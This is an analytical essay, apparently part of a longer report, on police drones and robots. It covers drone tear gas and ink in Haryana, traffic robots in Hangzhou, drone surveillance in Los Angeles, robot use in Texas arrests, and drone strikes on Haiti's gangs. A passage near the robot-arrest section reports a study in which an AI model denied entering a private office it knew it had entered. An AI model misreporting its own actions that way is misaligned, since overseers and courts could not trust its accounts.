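The camps stood on Punjab's side of the line and Haryana never tried to clear them, so their survival doesn't show that Haryana's drones failed. They lasted 400 days mostly because Punjab's government tolerated them, so the figure doesn't show how long people can hold out against gas. One of Punjab's ministers said the government had always supported the farmers, and it reportedly decided to act after industrialists complained about what the closed highway was costing them. Its operation worked against a few hundred people without their leaders, but might have gone very badly against thousands of people with tractors.

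The change of method fits the change of aim. Gas from drones could probably have driven the farmers out of their tents, but their trailers and stages would still have blocked the road, and the farmers could have returned when the air cleared, as they had at the barricades. To get traffic moving, Punjab had to take the farmers away and clear what they left behind.

It also needed its officers to obey, though an order to put a farmer on a bus is easier to carry out than an order to shoot him. Many of the farmers came from Punjab too, and some officers may have sympathised with them, but neither The Tribune nor Maktoob Media reports that any officer refused.

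### Drones with gas and ink

Haryana's police concluded that the drones had worked. On 30 August 2025 they demonstrated what they called a "contactless" crowd-control system, along with a written procedure for using it. According to The Tribune's *Police to deploy drones to manage large-scale protests*, police first warn the crowd through loudspeakers on the drones. If people stay, the drones spray them with indelible ink so that police can identify them later. In extreme situations, the drones drop tear gas.

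The state's police chief, Shatrujeet Kapur, said that drones could now do many tasks that used to require large forces, and that the drill showed how to control a protest with minimal manpower. By then DRIISHYA had trained 23 officers to fly the drones. The Week's *Haryana Police presents live demo of 'drone-based contactless' law and order management* (2025) reports that two companies of police and three riot vehicles also took part in the demonstration. Some of those officers may have played the crowd, but their presence makes the drill less convincing as evidence that drones can control a protest with few people.

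The ink in the plan addresses a weakness of gas, which affects everyone in the cloud alike. If the police give a clear warning and enough time, people who leave can avoid the ink, and only those who stay are marked. Under the deterrence condition, ink could raise the risk of punishment for people who disobey while adding little to the risk for those who obey.

That depends on people hearing the warning and being able to leave. At Shambhu the farmers could not even hear the drones. Ink also lands on medics, reporters and people trapped in the crowd as readily as on people throwing stones, so a stain shows only where someone stood, not what they did.

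Afterwards someone has to find the marked people, decide whether they have committed an offence and arrest them. The procedure would therefore only postpone much of the custodial work, but that could still save manpower. Arresting a stone-thrower in a crowd may take dozens of officers, while arresting him at home a week later may take two. Haryana was already moving towards enforcement after the event in 2024, when a police official said the state would cancel the passports of protesters whom cameras had linked to violence.

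Kapur's claim that drones need few people has had little public testing since the demonstration. On 15 August 2026, almost a year later, farmers on tractors and other vehicles tried to force their way to an Independence Day ceremony in the Haryana town of Hansi. They were demanding the arrest of a murder suspect. According to The Pioneer's *Farmers clash with police over Haryana murder* (2026), police charged at them with batons, and the protesters allegedly threw stones. Several officers were hurt, including the local police chief, and the police detained many protesters.

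That report mentions no drones. One report is weak evidence that none were used, and the police in Hansi may not have had a trained crew available. But Kapur had said drones would make this sort of close-quarters fight unnecessary.

Delhi, which has a separate police force, still relied on large numbers of personnel in October 2026. It deployed 6,000 against about 2,000 protesters from a youth movement called the Cockroach Janta Party, as Hindustan Times' *6,000 personnel, 2,000 protesters* (2026) reported. The authorities surrounded a central park with cordons to keep it closed for two days, and detained more than 150 people. The three-to-one ratio may reflect caution rather than need. In July, according to Human Rights Watch's *India* (2026), security forces had used tear gas and batons against the same movement's largely peaceful march.

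### The case for distance

Kapur argues for drones on grounds of safety as well as manpower. Police in Haryana used to break up protests with baton charges, which hurt people on both sides. He said officers do not have to confront protesters directly if a drone delivers the gas. The injuries at Hansi support him on this point. Distance protects protesters from batons and makes it harder for them to hit officers with stones.

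Gas guns are dangerous too. After a protest in the Albanian capital, Tirana, in November 2026, a man in hospital told monitors that someone had shot him in the forehead with a gas cartridge at close range. A canister dropped from a drone travels more slowly than one fired from a gun, but it comes from overhead, where people may not be looking. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights warn that it can hit people in the head or eye.

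Distance also removes one reason to hold back. An officer who fires gas at people nearby may end up breathing it. At Shambhu, the farmers used makeshift fans to blow the gas towards the police lines. A drone operator doesn't face that risk and can continue until the canisters run out.

Amnesty International objects to dropping tear gas from drones at all. It argues that drones may expose people to excessive amounts of the chemical, and that panic and confusion may prevent them from finding the best way out. When police fire gas from in front of a crowd, people can tell which way to go because the air behind them is clearer. Gas dropped from above can land in front of the crowd, behind it or in the middle, so people may not know which way to run. This may be why the worshippers at al-Aqsa ran in every direction.

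Little in the record from Gaza or Shambhu suggests that police used drones to make dispersal safer. In principle, a careful operator might disperse a crowd more safely than a line of police could. A drone's camera can show a blocked street that an officer behind a shield can't see, and the operator could gas one side of a square and leave the other open.

### Rules for police drones

Kapur, an Indian police official, said police handled the 2024 farmers' protest with "minimum use of force" and that drones proved particularly successful. Sibash Kabiraj, a police commissioner, said contactless systems would let police maintain order without intervening directly in crowds. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the thousands of gas grenades police used on the first day alone, since gassing a crowd is a use of force even when officers do it from a distance.

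The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) covers particular weapons and situations, especially assemblies. An advance version from the United Nations (2019) sets out five general principles: legality, precaution, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. Broadly, police need a legal basis for using force, must plan to avoid it, must use no more than the situation requires and the aim justifies, and must not discriminate in whom they use it against. The guidance also covers testing, training and medical help.

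Amnesty International argued that pushing barricades aside at Shambhu was unlikely to injure anyone or cause serious damage, so the police had no need to disperse the crowd. It said police should use gas only as a last resort, even against widespread violence, and only after a spoken warning and a chance to leave. Haryana's later procedure does begin with a warning. The police can reply that people who remove a barricade with tractors may soon drive through, endangering the officers behind it.

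The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, focused on the missing legal basis in a letter to the state authorities, calling the use of drones at the protests unregulated, disproportionate and unconstitutional. It pointed out that India's Drone Rules of 2021 mainly govern private operators and "do not prescribe any standards or limitations for their use by government agencies". An internal police procedure such as Haryana's can fill part of this gap, but the police can change it themselves.

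Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, foresaw much of this in 2014. He asked whether the law should allow police to use remote-controlled weapons as readily as it allows armies to. He warned that officers may be tempted not to consider whether they are using too much force when a weapon is labelled "less lethal". He also warned that as officers become less personally involved, it becomes harder to say "who is responsible if things go wrong" (Common Dreams, 2014). Kapur later unintentionally illustrated the concern about treating police like armies when he compared police drones to the Indian air force, which had destroyed enemy bases in 2025 without crossing the border.

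Responsibility was hard to trace at Shambhu, where newspapers disagreed on whether the drones belonged to a federal force or a state company. Every drone in these cases seems to have had a human operator, so somebody decided to drop each load. But a protester gassed from the air does not see the operator's face or number, as one beaten by an officer may. Drones also reduce the number of people who might refuse, because a handful of trained operators can gas a whole crowd, while a baton charge depends on many officers, any of whom can hold back.

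The same questions came up in Albania on 28 November 2026, when thousands of people in Tirana demanded the resignation of the prime minister, Edi Rama. ABC News' *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (2026) reported that the march began peacefully, but that small masked groups broke windows and some protesters threw rocks and petrol bombs. Police responded with water cannon and tear gas. 24 Orë's *Tymi mbulon sheshin "Skënderbej", policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët* (2026) reported that drones dropped some of the gas, and that protesters were still in the main square at five in the afternoon. The same outlet, which is hostile to the government, reported in *Shikoni pamjet* (2026) that there were nearly 2,000 police that day.

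Protesters or bystanders photographed a drone that had come down. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?*, its circuit board carried the name of Specrys, the Israeli company that supplies the launching system to Israel's forces. The newspaper also said that people in the crowd received no warning before the drones were used.

Albania's ombudsman wrote to the Tirana police the next day. MCN TV's *Plumba gome dhe gaz në protestë* (2026) reports that he told them to preserve the drones' footage and the radio traffic, and asked who had ordered the use of force. He also asked for the time, the place, the order and the warning given each time drones released gas. He has promised to publish the police's answer or announce that they gave none.

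## Patrol robots and drones that can watch and warn but not arrest

Police also use unarmed robots and drones to film people, detect some offences and play warnings. In 2026, Hangzhou, China, had robots at its road junctions, and Los Angeles flew drones over protests. Officers still made the arrests in both cities.

### Hangzhou's traffic robots

On 1 May 2026 Hangzhou's traffic police put 15 robots on duty around West Lake, in time for the Labour Day crowds. The wheeled robots, made by the local company SUPCON, are 1.88 metres tall and weigh 98 kilograms. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how they use cameras and radar to detect e-bike riders without helmets, cars that stop over the line and pedestrians who cross on red, and then play a polite warning. The robots also give directions to tourists and move their arms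 in time with the traffic lights, as an officer would.

The robots are autonomous in the narrow sense that they move between preset positions at a junction without remote control, while police monitor them from a central platform. Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, explains that a robot only records an offence and sends the file to a police centre, where a person decides how to respond. Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment, and the robot has no way to stop a cyclist who ignores its warning.

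By August, according to SUPCON, the robots had issued more than 170,000 warnings, and monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines had fallen by more than 40 per cent. Reuters could not verify these figures, and the traffic police did not respond to its request for comment. The number of warnings is plausible, since it works out at about a hundred per robot per day. The fall in offences is harder to judge, because AsiaOne gives no figures for junctions without robots. If SUPCON measured the fall from the holiday crowds in May, quieter months would have had fewer offences anyway.

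If the fall is real, it is notable because a warning carries no penalty. Some riders may have expected a fine to follow, and others may have forgotten their helmets and felt embarrassed. Wearing a helmet is so little trouble that, under the deterrence condition, a slight push may be enough. A man the police want to arrest would lose his liberty by obeying, so a polite reminder is unlikely to persuade him.

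Mistakes also matter less when a robot can only warn. SUPCON says its robots recognise violations with more than 95 per cent accuracy. If one warning in twenty went to somebody who had done nothing wrong, the robots would have issued 8,500 mistaken warnings in less than four months. That many mistaken arrests would be a scandal, but few people would have minded the warnings much.

SUPCON says nearly 50 of its robots now work in about eight Chinese cities, and it expects close to 200 by the end of 2026.

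### Security robots in the United States

Dublin, Ohio, had less success with a patrol robot. *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year* (Vugrincic, 2026) reports that the person-sized robot began patrolling a parking garage on 25 July 2025. When the city ended the trial on 12 May 2026, the robot had identified no crimes, issued no tickets and helped with no arrests. A spokeswoman said it "did not fully meet our operational needs".

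The lack of arrests is weak evidence on its own. There may have been little crime in the garage, or the cameras may have deterred thieves. The city's decision is stronger evidence because of the price. Dublin had agreed to pay $128,080 for two robots for a year, or about $64,000 each. An American security guard earns about $40,000 a year, and one post needs more than four guards to cover every hour of the week. A robot that could do a guard's whole job would have cost far less than the guards needed for one post.

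Other customers have also stopped using security robots. In 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, the news organisation Proof News counted at least 21 US deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Some of these were short trials, and Salem, Oregon, cited a lack of money, so the count doesn't measure how well the robots worked. But San Antonio's airport cited its robot's failure to respond efficiently to a door alarm during a one-month test.

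A video that reached *America's Funniest Home Videos* shows a robot in Tempe, Arizona, ordering an onlooker to leave the premises and the onlooker outwitting it. Adam Pioth, who posted the video, went back often and noticed that the robots had stopped telling him he was trespassing and would just look at him and move on slowly. People soon learn whether anyone will come if they ignore a robot's order. In Hangzhou, by contrast, the police receive the file.

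Knightscope, which made Dublin's robot and held the most contracts in Proof News's count, has since bought a company that supplies human guards. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, said neither technology nor people can do everything, but "the combination can be very powerful".

### Drones over Los Angeles

In 2025 the Los Angeles police launched a programme called Drone as First Responder, whose stated purpose was to get a camera to an emergency before officers arrived. The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* used flight data analysed by the researcher John Wiseman to show that police also sent the drones to demonstrations. On 31 January 2026 they launched drones at least 31 times over a protest against deportation raids, and on 28 March they launched them 32 times over a rally against President Trump.

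The drones began circling the March rally at 2 p.m. Police ordered the crowd to disperse at 5:30, and the flights continued until 9. Officers arrested 75 people, 74 of them for failing to leave when ordered. Police on the ground had also done the enforcing in January, when they fired tear gas at demonstrators who stayed after dark.

Lieutenant Matthew Jacobs told The Intercept that the police record only when a crime is occurring. "We're looking for specific people," he said, but he added that commanders sometimes just want to see how big a crowd is. The police keep the footage indefinitely. Skydio, the manufacturer, says the drone's camera can identify a person from more than 2,500 feet (about 760 metres) away. Its chief executive has demonstrated two officers operating eight drones, so surveillance from the air needs very few people.

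Maftah (2026), in *Drone as First Responder*, a review for the police oversight board in Berkeley, California, found good evidence that drones reach a scene three to five minutes faster than officers, but none that they help solve more crimes. In San Francisco, the share of cases solved rose by an average of 10 per cent for three types of crime to which police often sent drones, and by 67 per cent for four types to which they rarely or never did. Most of this difference comes from arson, because the share of arson cases solved almost tripled. Without arson, the second figure falls to 23 per cent. Maftah warns that the comparison cannot show cause and effect.

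### Arresting people later

Footage lets police make an arrest later, away from the scene of the offence. In a crowd, officers have to catch a man before he runs, often with his friends around him. If they have him on film, they can identify him afterwards, find out where he lives and choose when to arrest him. They can wait until he is alone, or start with the organisers. Haryana's plan to spray protesters with ink is also meant to let police identify people later.

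The Intercept reports no arrest of this kind in Los Angeles. California law limits the tactic because failing to disperse is a misdemeanour, which prosecutors generally have one year to charge. A government that controls its courts could ignore such a deadline.

Each arrest still takes officers. If cameras identify 1,000 people, and finding and bringing in each one takes two officers four hours, the arrests take 8,000 hours of police work. Police need 1,000 officers to finish in one eight-hour shift, or 50 if they spread the arrests over twenty shifts. Footage lets them spread the arrests out, so a government needs fewer officers at any one time, but the total work stays about the same. The prisoners also need cells and guards.

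Needing fewer officers makes refusal less likely. A government that needs 1,000 officers tonight has to use nearly everyone it has, including those who sympathise with the protesters. If it needs only 50, it can pick the most willing. Those officers also arrest people one at a time at home, without a crowd to shame them or fight back.

Filming can also weaken people's reason to obey an order to leave. On 28 March, nine drone flights began before the police told anyone to leave. Jacobs's assurance about recording would protect people who left promptly, but only if they believed it. If they expect trouble just for attending, they have less reason to leave on time. They may also stay at home next time, and some governments would welcome that. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes the United Nations experts Christof Heyns and Maina Kiai, who warned that recording people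 at an assembly can discourage them from exercising their rights.

### Arming the machines

American law restricts armed drones. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 forbids flying a drone fitted with a dangerous weapon without the Federal Aviation Administration's permission. The Act defines a dangerous weapon as one that can readily kill or seriously injure, so lawyers could argue about whether tear gas counts. Some states have their own rules. North Dakota's 2015 law bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones.

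These rules cover aircraft, not ground robots. In July 2016, a gunman shot police officers in Dallas, Texas. After hours of negotiation failed, police sent in a robot carrying an explosive and killed him. Experts told The Texas Tribune that American police had never killed anyone with a robot before (*Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say*, 2016).

Police in Lubbock, also in Texas, used a robot to help take a man alive in September 2024. When officers went to a hotel to detain him for a parole violation, he locked himself in his room and fired at them, and a police sniper shot him. According to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024), officers knew he was still armed, so they sent in a bomb-disposal robot. He threw a sheet over it. Counter-IED Report's *Texas* describes how the human operator shook the sheet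 off and released tear gas into the room. After several minutes the man crawled out through a broken window, and the operator drove the robot on top of him.

Reports that the robot pinned him are therefore correct, though they disagree on whether it held him against the ground or a wall. tech360.tv reports that it held him against a wall, and that officers from SWAT, a police unit for high-risk operations, then moved in and arrested him. A person controlled the robot throughout, and the man was already wounded and gassed when it reached him. The robot spared officers from approaching a gunman and briefly held him down with its weight.

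### Why an arrest is hard to automate

*Approaching* the person is the part machines already do best. More than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, according to company data in Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025). Sending a robot first is safer for officers, and many suspects may give up when one arrives. But a healthy adult can outrun a slow robot or shut a door on it.

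The officer then has to *read the person's intent*. A man who puts his hand in his coat may be reaching for a knife, a phone or his identity card, and the officer has perhaps a second to decide. The man's tone of voice helps, as does anything he has already said. Human Rights Watch adds that people may not know how to behave in front of a machine. They may look frightened or agitated because a robot is approaching, and the robot may treat this as a threat.

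If the man resists, someone has to grip him firmly enough that he can't pull free but not so firmly that it breaks his wrist. The right amount of force changes as he twists, and it differs between a frail pensioner and a heavy drunk. An officer feels the arm move and adjusts without thinking. A robot needs sensors and motors that can do the same within a fraction of a second.

To restrain someone who resists, officers have to force his hands together and fasten them. One officer often holds him still while another puts on the handcuffs, so a robot working alone would need to do both at once. It would also have to monitor his breathing, because he can suffocate if he is lying face down with weight on his back.

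Searching an arrested man means feeling through his clothing and telling a key from a blade by touch. A missed blade endangers everyone who deals with him later, including other prisoners. He then has to be taken to the car. He can walk there if he cooperates, but if he goes limp, someone has to carry perhaps 80 kilograms down the stairs and get him through the car door without hitting his head.

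Throughout an arrest, the officer has to reduce the force when resistance stops. This is difficult even for people, because a man struggling to breathe can look as if he is trying to escape. A robot that tightened its grip whenever he moved could kill him. In principle, a machine might do better than an angry officer, since it could measure pulse and pressure and would not lose its temper, but it would still need to judge correctly what his movements meant.

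A remote operator could supply some of this judgement, as in Lubbock. But the operator sees the man through a camera, feels little or nothing of his movements and reacts after a delay. These limits matter more when a robot is holding someone's arm than when it is driving up to a window.

### Necessity and proportionality

The rules of necessity and proportionality that apply to tear gas also govern arrests. United Nations principles from 1990 also require officers to try non-violent means first, and allow them to use lethal force intentionally only when they cannot otherwise protect life.

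*A Hazard to Human Rights*, by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would struggle with each of these tests. To judge necessity, a machine would have to tell a real threat from an apparent one. To judge proportionality, it would have to weigh factors such as a suspect's mental state, which officers assess case by case. It would also have to calm people down, since officers often avoid force by appealing to a person's reason or feelings. The report holds out little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a human could.

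Human Rights Watch co-founded a campaign for a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Although the campaign is not about robots that make arrests, its tests still apply to them because an arrest is also a use of force. The argument is weaker against remotely operated robots, because a person would still decide when to use force and how much.

A robot could make some force unnecessary because it has no life to defend. If a man with a knife attacks it, it can back away or let him damage it, while an officer might have to shoot in self-defense. Human Rights Watch accepts that machines would not act out of fear or anger, but argues that they would also lack the reluctance to hurt people that restrains many officers. That reluctance is real but unreliable, as police shootings show. A police force could program a robot to hold back, but a government could also program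 one to be brutal.

Recent research supports part of Human Rights Watch's case. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when given the situations as text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

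The researchers designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict how often robots would fail in ordinary use. But they suggest that a model can give a sensible written answer about when to use force and still misjudge a person in front of it. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 also denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. Courts rely partly on an officer's account to decide whether an arrest was lawful, but they would need an independent recording of anything a robot did.

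### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots were improving very quickly by the end of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had language models control a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. The real G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, less than half the weight of many of the men it would have to restrain.

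*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable model for controlling robots. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported its success rates on particular tasks in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The model closed the lid of a toolbox 93 per cent of the time, a task its predecessor always failed. It took down a hanging cup and set it on a table 75 per cent of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52 per cent of the time. On Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models sorted metal brackets with 96 per cent success, though 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials.

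Arresting a person is harder than placing a bracket because the person can pull away, and a mistake can cause an injury that the robot can't undo by trying again. Even 96 per cent reliability at each step would be too low. If a robot performed each of the seven parts of an arrest that reliably, and failures were independent, it would complete all seven only about 75 per cent of the time (0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75). At that rate, about 19 of the 75 arrests made in Los Angeles on 28 March would have gone wrong at some point.

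These limits may not last. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, reports that relative capabilities on its index rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising only 2.4-fold in the previous year. Over the same three months, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent on five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. Precision tasks improved most, after a year without measurable progress. Language models now hold the top two places on the index, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

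Playground also found that robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. It forecasts that, if the recent pace continues, the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, but will take minutes on each. But an officer restraining someone who is struggling to break free has to react within a second.

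## Drone strikes on Haiti's gangs and the later ground offensive

In March 2025 Haiti's government began attacking the gangs of its capital, Port-au-Prince, with small drones carrying explosives. In less than eleven months the drones killed more than 1,200 people, but the gangs still controlled most of the city. In late 2026 police and soldiers, many of them foreign, moved into several gang strongholds while the drone strikes continued.

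The gangs became very powerful after the assassination of President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021. The main ones belong to an alliance called Viv Ansanm. They charge tolls on the main roads, kidnap people for ransom and rule neighbourhoods that the police left years ago. ABC News' *Haitians dare to dream of new life as forces sharpen attacks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that more than 20,000 people have been killed across Haiti in five years. Haiti has roughly 10,000 police officers, according to a Haitian Times article reproduced in Carroll's *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (2026). With a population of nearly 12 million, the country has fewer than one officer per 1,000 people.

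### The task force

Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created a task force to carry out the strikes. According to the UN's *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026), it consists of police and army officers and foreign contractors. The contractor is Vectus Global, a company led by Erik Prince, who founded the military firm Blackwater. The US State Department has licensed Vectus to export its services to Haiti.

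The government has disclosed little else. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that the international community has received no information about the task force's mandate or composition. Amnesty International, in *Haiti*, was still asking in May 2026 who operated the drones and under what law. It is therefore unclear whether Haitian officers or foreign contractors choose the targets.

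The drones are quadcopters. Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians, Human Rights Watch* (2026) describes how their controllers track suspects on live video and steer between buildings and moving vehicles. Remote operation still carries some risk. In August 2025 an explosive drone accidentally went off at a police base and killed two officers. The task force also fires from helicopters, and some UN figures combine drone strikes with helicopter fire.

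A government with so few police had good reason to try drones, which could kill people in gang strongholds without anyone having to fight their way in. When police and Vectus attacked one stronghold, Grand Ravine, in late 2026, local media reported that officers had not entered it since 2017.

### What Human Rights Watch found

In March 2026 Human Rights Watch reported that drone strikes had killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 43 adults and 17 children who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups. At least 49 of the injured were also reportedly not members.

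Human Rights Watch (2026) based its analysis on attacks reported by organisations operating in Haiti, according to a map caption. Its researchers also interviewed doctors, relatives of victims and community leaders. They analysed seven videos of armed drones and, according to The Republic, traced four of the videos to Port-au-Prince. The interviews and videos show how particular strikes happened, but the totals depend mostly on other organisations' records.

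There were 141 drone operations, according to both the passage of the report quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* and News Americas' *Is Haiti Becoming The Caribbean's First Drone War Zone?* (2026). Of these, 29 took place from August to October and 57 from November to 21 January, which leaves 55 for the first five months. One operation can use more than one drone, so the number of explosions was probably higher. On average, each operation killed almost nine people. More than 40 per cent of the deaths came after 1 December, so about 500 people died in under eight weeks.

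The UN human rights office also counted 60 people without gang ties killed and 49 injured in drone and helicopter operations up to 15 January. These totals match Human Rights Watch's, although the UN office divides the dead into 47 adults and 13 children. The two organisations probably relied on much of the same data, so the match is weak confirmation.

If the figures are right, about 5 per cent of the people killed by drones were not gang members. The UN office estimated that 16 per cent of those killed or injured in all security operations over roughly the same period were uninvolved. These figures suggest that drones hit bystanders less often than police on the ground did, but the true share of bystanders among those killed by drones could be much higher, because someone had to decide after each strike who had belonged to a gang. In a neighbourhood ruled by gangs, it is easy to mistake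 a dead young man for a member, and gangs may have forced some of the actual members to join.

Sources give different counts of the civilian victims even for one well-documented strike. *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH, describes how the security forces sent two drones to a birthday celebration for a gang leader, Steevenson Albert, in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood on 20 September 2025. His gang was giving out gifts at a sports centre. Human Rights Watch found that the explosion killed ten people who did not belong to the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, counted 15 civilians, including eight children, while the UN office mentioned four children who had been playing in the street.

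Human Rights Watch called the strikes apparently unlawful. In several videos, the people targeted did not seem to be doing anything violent. In its defense, the government can cite the gangs' own violence, such as the beheading of at least 19 people, 12 of them elderly women, in the Cité Soleil district in August 2026. Such killings are a strong argument for using force against gangs, but a much weaker one for bombing a party. Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) reports that the UN had received no information that the authorities were investigating casualties of the operations.

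### Many deaths, little territory

The gangs still controlled about 90 per cent of Port-au-Prince in March 2026, according to The Republic, but a UN official had given about the same figure in July 2025. The number seems to be a rough estimate that news reports repeat, and it would hardly change if the gangs lost a small district.

From July to September 2025 the gangs did not advance within the capital and lost some neighbourhoods, but their attacks spread to outlying areas, according to HaitiLibre's *3rd quarter 2025, 1,247 people killed and 710 injured* (2025). The table covers later months. Its casualty figures come from BINUH, the UN's political office in Haiti, as reported in BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the human rights situation in Haiti* (2026), Small Wars Journal, Le Nouvelliste's *Over 1,400 dead and 656 injured in the second quarter, reports BINUH* (2026) and Global Issues' *Haiti*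 (2026). The last column draws on the Panel of Experts, a July report to the Security Council by the United Nations (2026), and Global Issues.

| Period | People killed in Haiti | Share of dead and injured from security operations | Gang control |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 1,523 | 62% | Advance in the capital slowed |
| January–March 2026 | 1,642 | 69% | Several downtown gangs disrupted; no gang territory fully retaken by 1 March |
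| April–June 2026 | 1,408 | 40% | Gangs out of some strategic sites; gains "partial and fragile" |
| July–September 2026 | 1,167 | More than half | Gangs regain a foothold in Bel-Air and La Saline |

Deaths fell after March 2026, mainly because security operations killed fewer people. Applying BINUH's percentages to its totals implies that gangs killed or injured about 745 people in the last quarter of 2025 and at least 730 in the third quarter of 2026. In between, the number rose to more than 1,100, partly because rival gangs were fighting each other. These figures are national, so gang violence may still have fallen in parts of the capital, but they are not evidence that the strikes had left the gangs much less able to hurt people.

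No major gang leader had been killed or captured. The Panel of Experts notes that the ground operations aimed to weaken the gangs' networks rather than hit their leaders, so this was not entirely a failure by the government's own aims. It also found that informers in the police and government often warned the leaders, who escaped with their most trusted men and left the junior ones behind.

The gangs adapted, much as Kurdish villagers had when British aircraft bombed them in the 1920s. Leaders dug underground shelters, moved constantly and surrounded themselves with civilians. After security forces attacked the gangs' road checkpoints, the gangs hid the checkpoints, tightened their hold on the offices where Haitians collect money sent from abroad, and disguised themselves as police. The Panel reports that some gangs also paid for funerals and medical care for residents killed or hurt in the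 operations, which helped them keep control.

One woman told Human Rights Watch that a drone had hit her cousin's truck and killed her. The government could carry out the strike, but gangs still controlled the street, and the woman could not recover the body because she would have had to pay them for it.

Residents who helped the police were also in danger after the police left. After a large operation in Croix-des-Bouquets in November 2025, the 400 Mawozo gang killed 22 residents it suspected of collaborating. The government needs residents' help to identify gang members, but it cannot protect those residents from the air.

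### Soldiers on the ground

The Security Council had authorised a Gang Suppression Force to replace a small Kenyan-led mission in October 2025. CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti* gives its planned strength as 5,500. The first new troops arrived about six months later, and the force was still not fully deployed in November 2026.

Soldiers came much faster after gang members ambushed one of the force's armoured vehicles on 18 October 2026 and kidnapped four Salvadoran aviation technicians. *El Salvador's Troops Are Fighting Haiti's Gangs. Who Is Protecting Civilians?* (2026) reports that El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, first sent 100 special forces and then announced more than 2,000 troops. About 2,500 eventually arrived and have worked largely on their own. The four technicians were still missing on 4 December.

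The Salvadorans attacked the main homes of two powerful gang leaders, known as Jeff and Lanmò San Jou, but killed neither. In mid-November Haitian police announced that they had retaken the national football stadium, which gangs had held for two years. Rojas (2026), in *Haiti Police Retake Stadium From Gangs*, reports that Salvadoran troops then guarded it.

On 19 November police and the task force entered Martissant, a district on the main road from the capital to the south. Gangs had seized it in 2021, and this was the first significant operation there since. ABC News' *Heavy fighting erupts in Haiti as armed forces fight gangs* (2026) cites local reports of explosive drones and a police video of armoured vehicles driving through the area. Police said they had killed at least 34 suspected gang members.

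The next target was Carrefour, a crowded coastal suburb that gangs had controlled for more than two years. Salvadoran soldiers and Haitian police landed there by boat on 2 December, and two helicopters joined the fighting. Jamaica Observer's *Haiti launches new operation into gang-controlled territory* (2026) reports that Fils-Aimé said the police, the army, foreign mercenaries and the Salvadorans were taking part. By the next day, the authorities had announced they had recovered a power plant and the coastguard headquarters.

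The second claim was somewhat exaggerated. According to *Haiti and El Salvador forces secure base near Port-au-Prince* (2026), the coastguard base was the last place in Carrefour where the state still had a presence, though gangs were putting it under intense pressure. The soldiers were reinforcing it rather than taking it back. Bukele's video of the operation shows a robot dog with a weapon on its back patrolling inside a building, but nobody has reported that it fired at anyone or guarded the place alone.

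Elsewhere on 2 December, Haiti's army said it had retaken the National Penitentiary, the country's largest prison. The Gang Suppression Force cleared roads north of the capital, and vigilantes joined the fight against the gangs.

Some people in the capital soon noticed a difference. Jean Robert André got a job clearing rubbish around a large public hospital that had been closed for years. "My heart was pounding that first morning," he told the Associated Press. He found burned-out cars and makeshift barricades in the streets outside. Dozens of people also went to inspect their damaged homes in a downtown neighbourhood that gangs had controlled until recently. They could move back only if the gangs stayed away for months.

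### Whether the ground was held

In early December 2026 it was still too soon to tell whether the government could keep control of the areas it had retaken. Salvadoran soldiers were still patrolling around the stadium on 27 November, about two weeks after the police announced its recapture. The government had held the power plant in Carrefour for only a few days, and fighting continued in Martissant.

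Security forces had a poor record of holding the areas they retook. They drove gangs out of Bel-Air and La Saline early in 2026, but the gangs gradually returned. In March, the Panel of Experts warned that security forces were doing too little to consolidate control of reclaimed areas, and that gangs were attacking the hillside town of Kenscoff partly to draw the forces away from those areas. In Carrefour, no police had worked at the local station for more than three years, and gangs set it on fire during the offensive.

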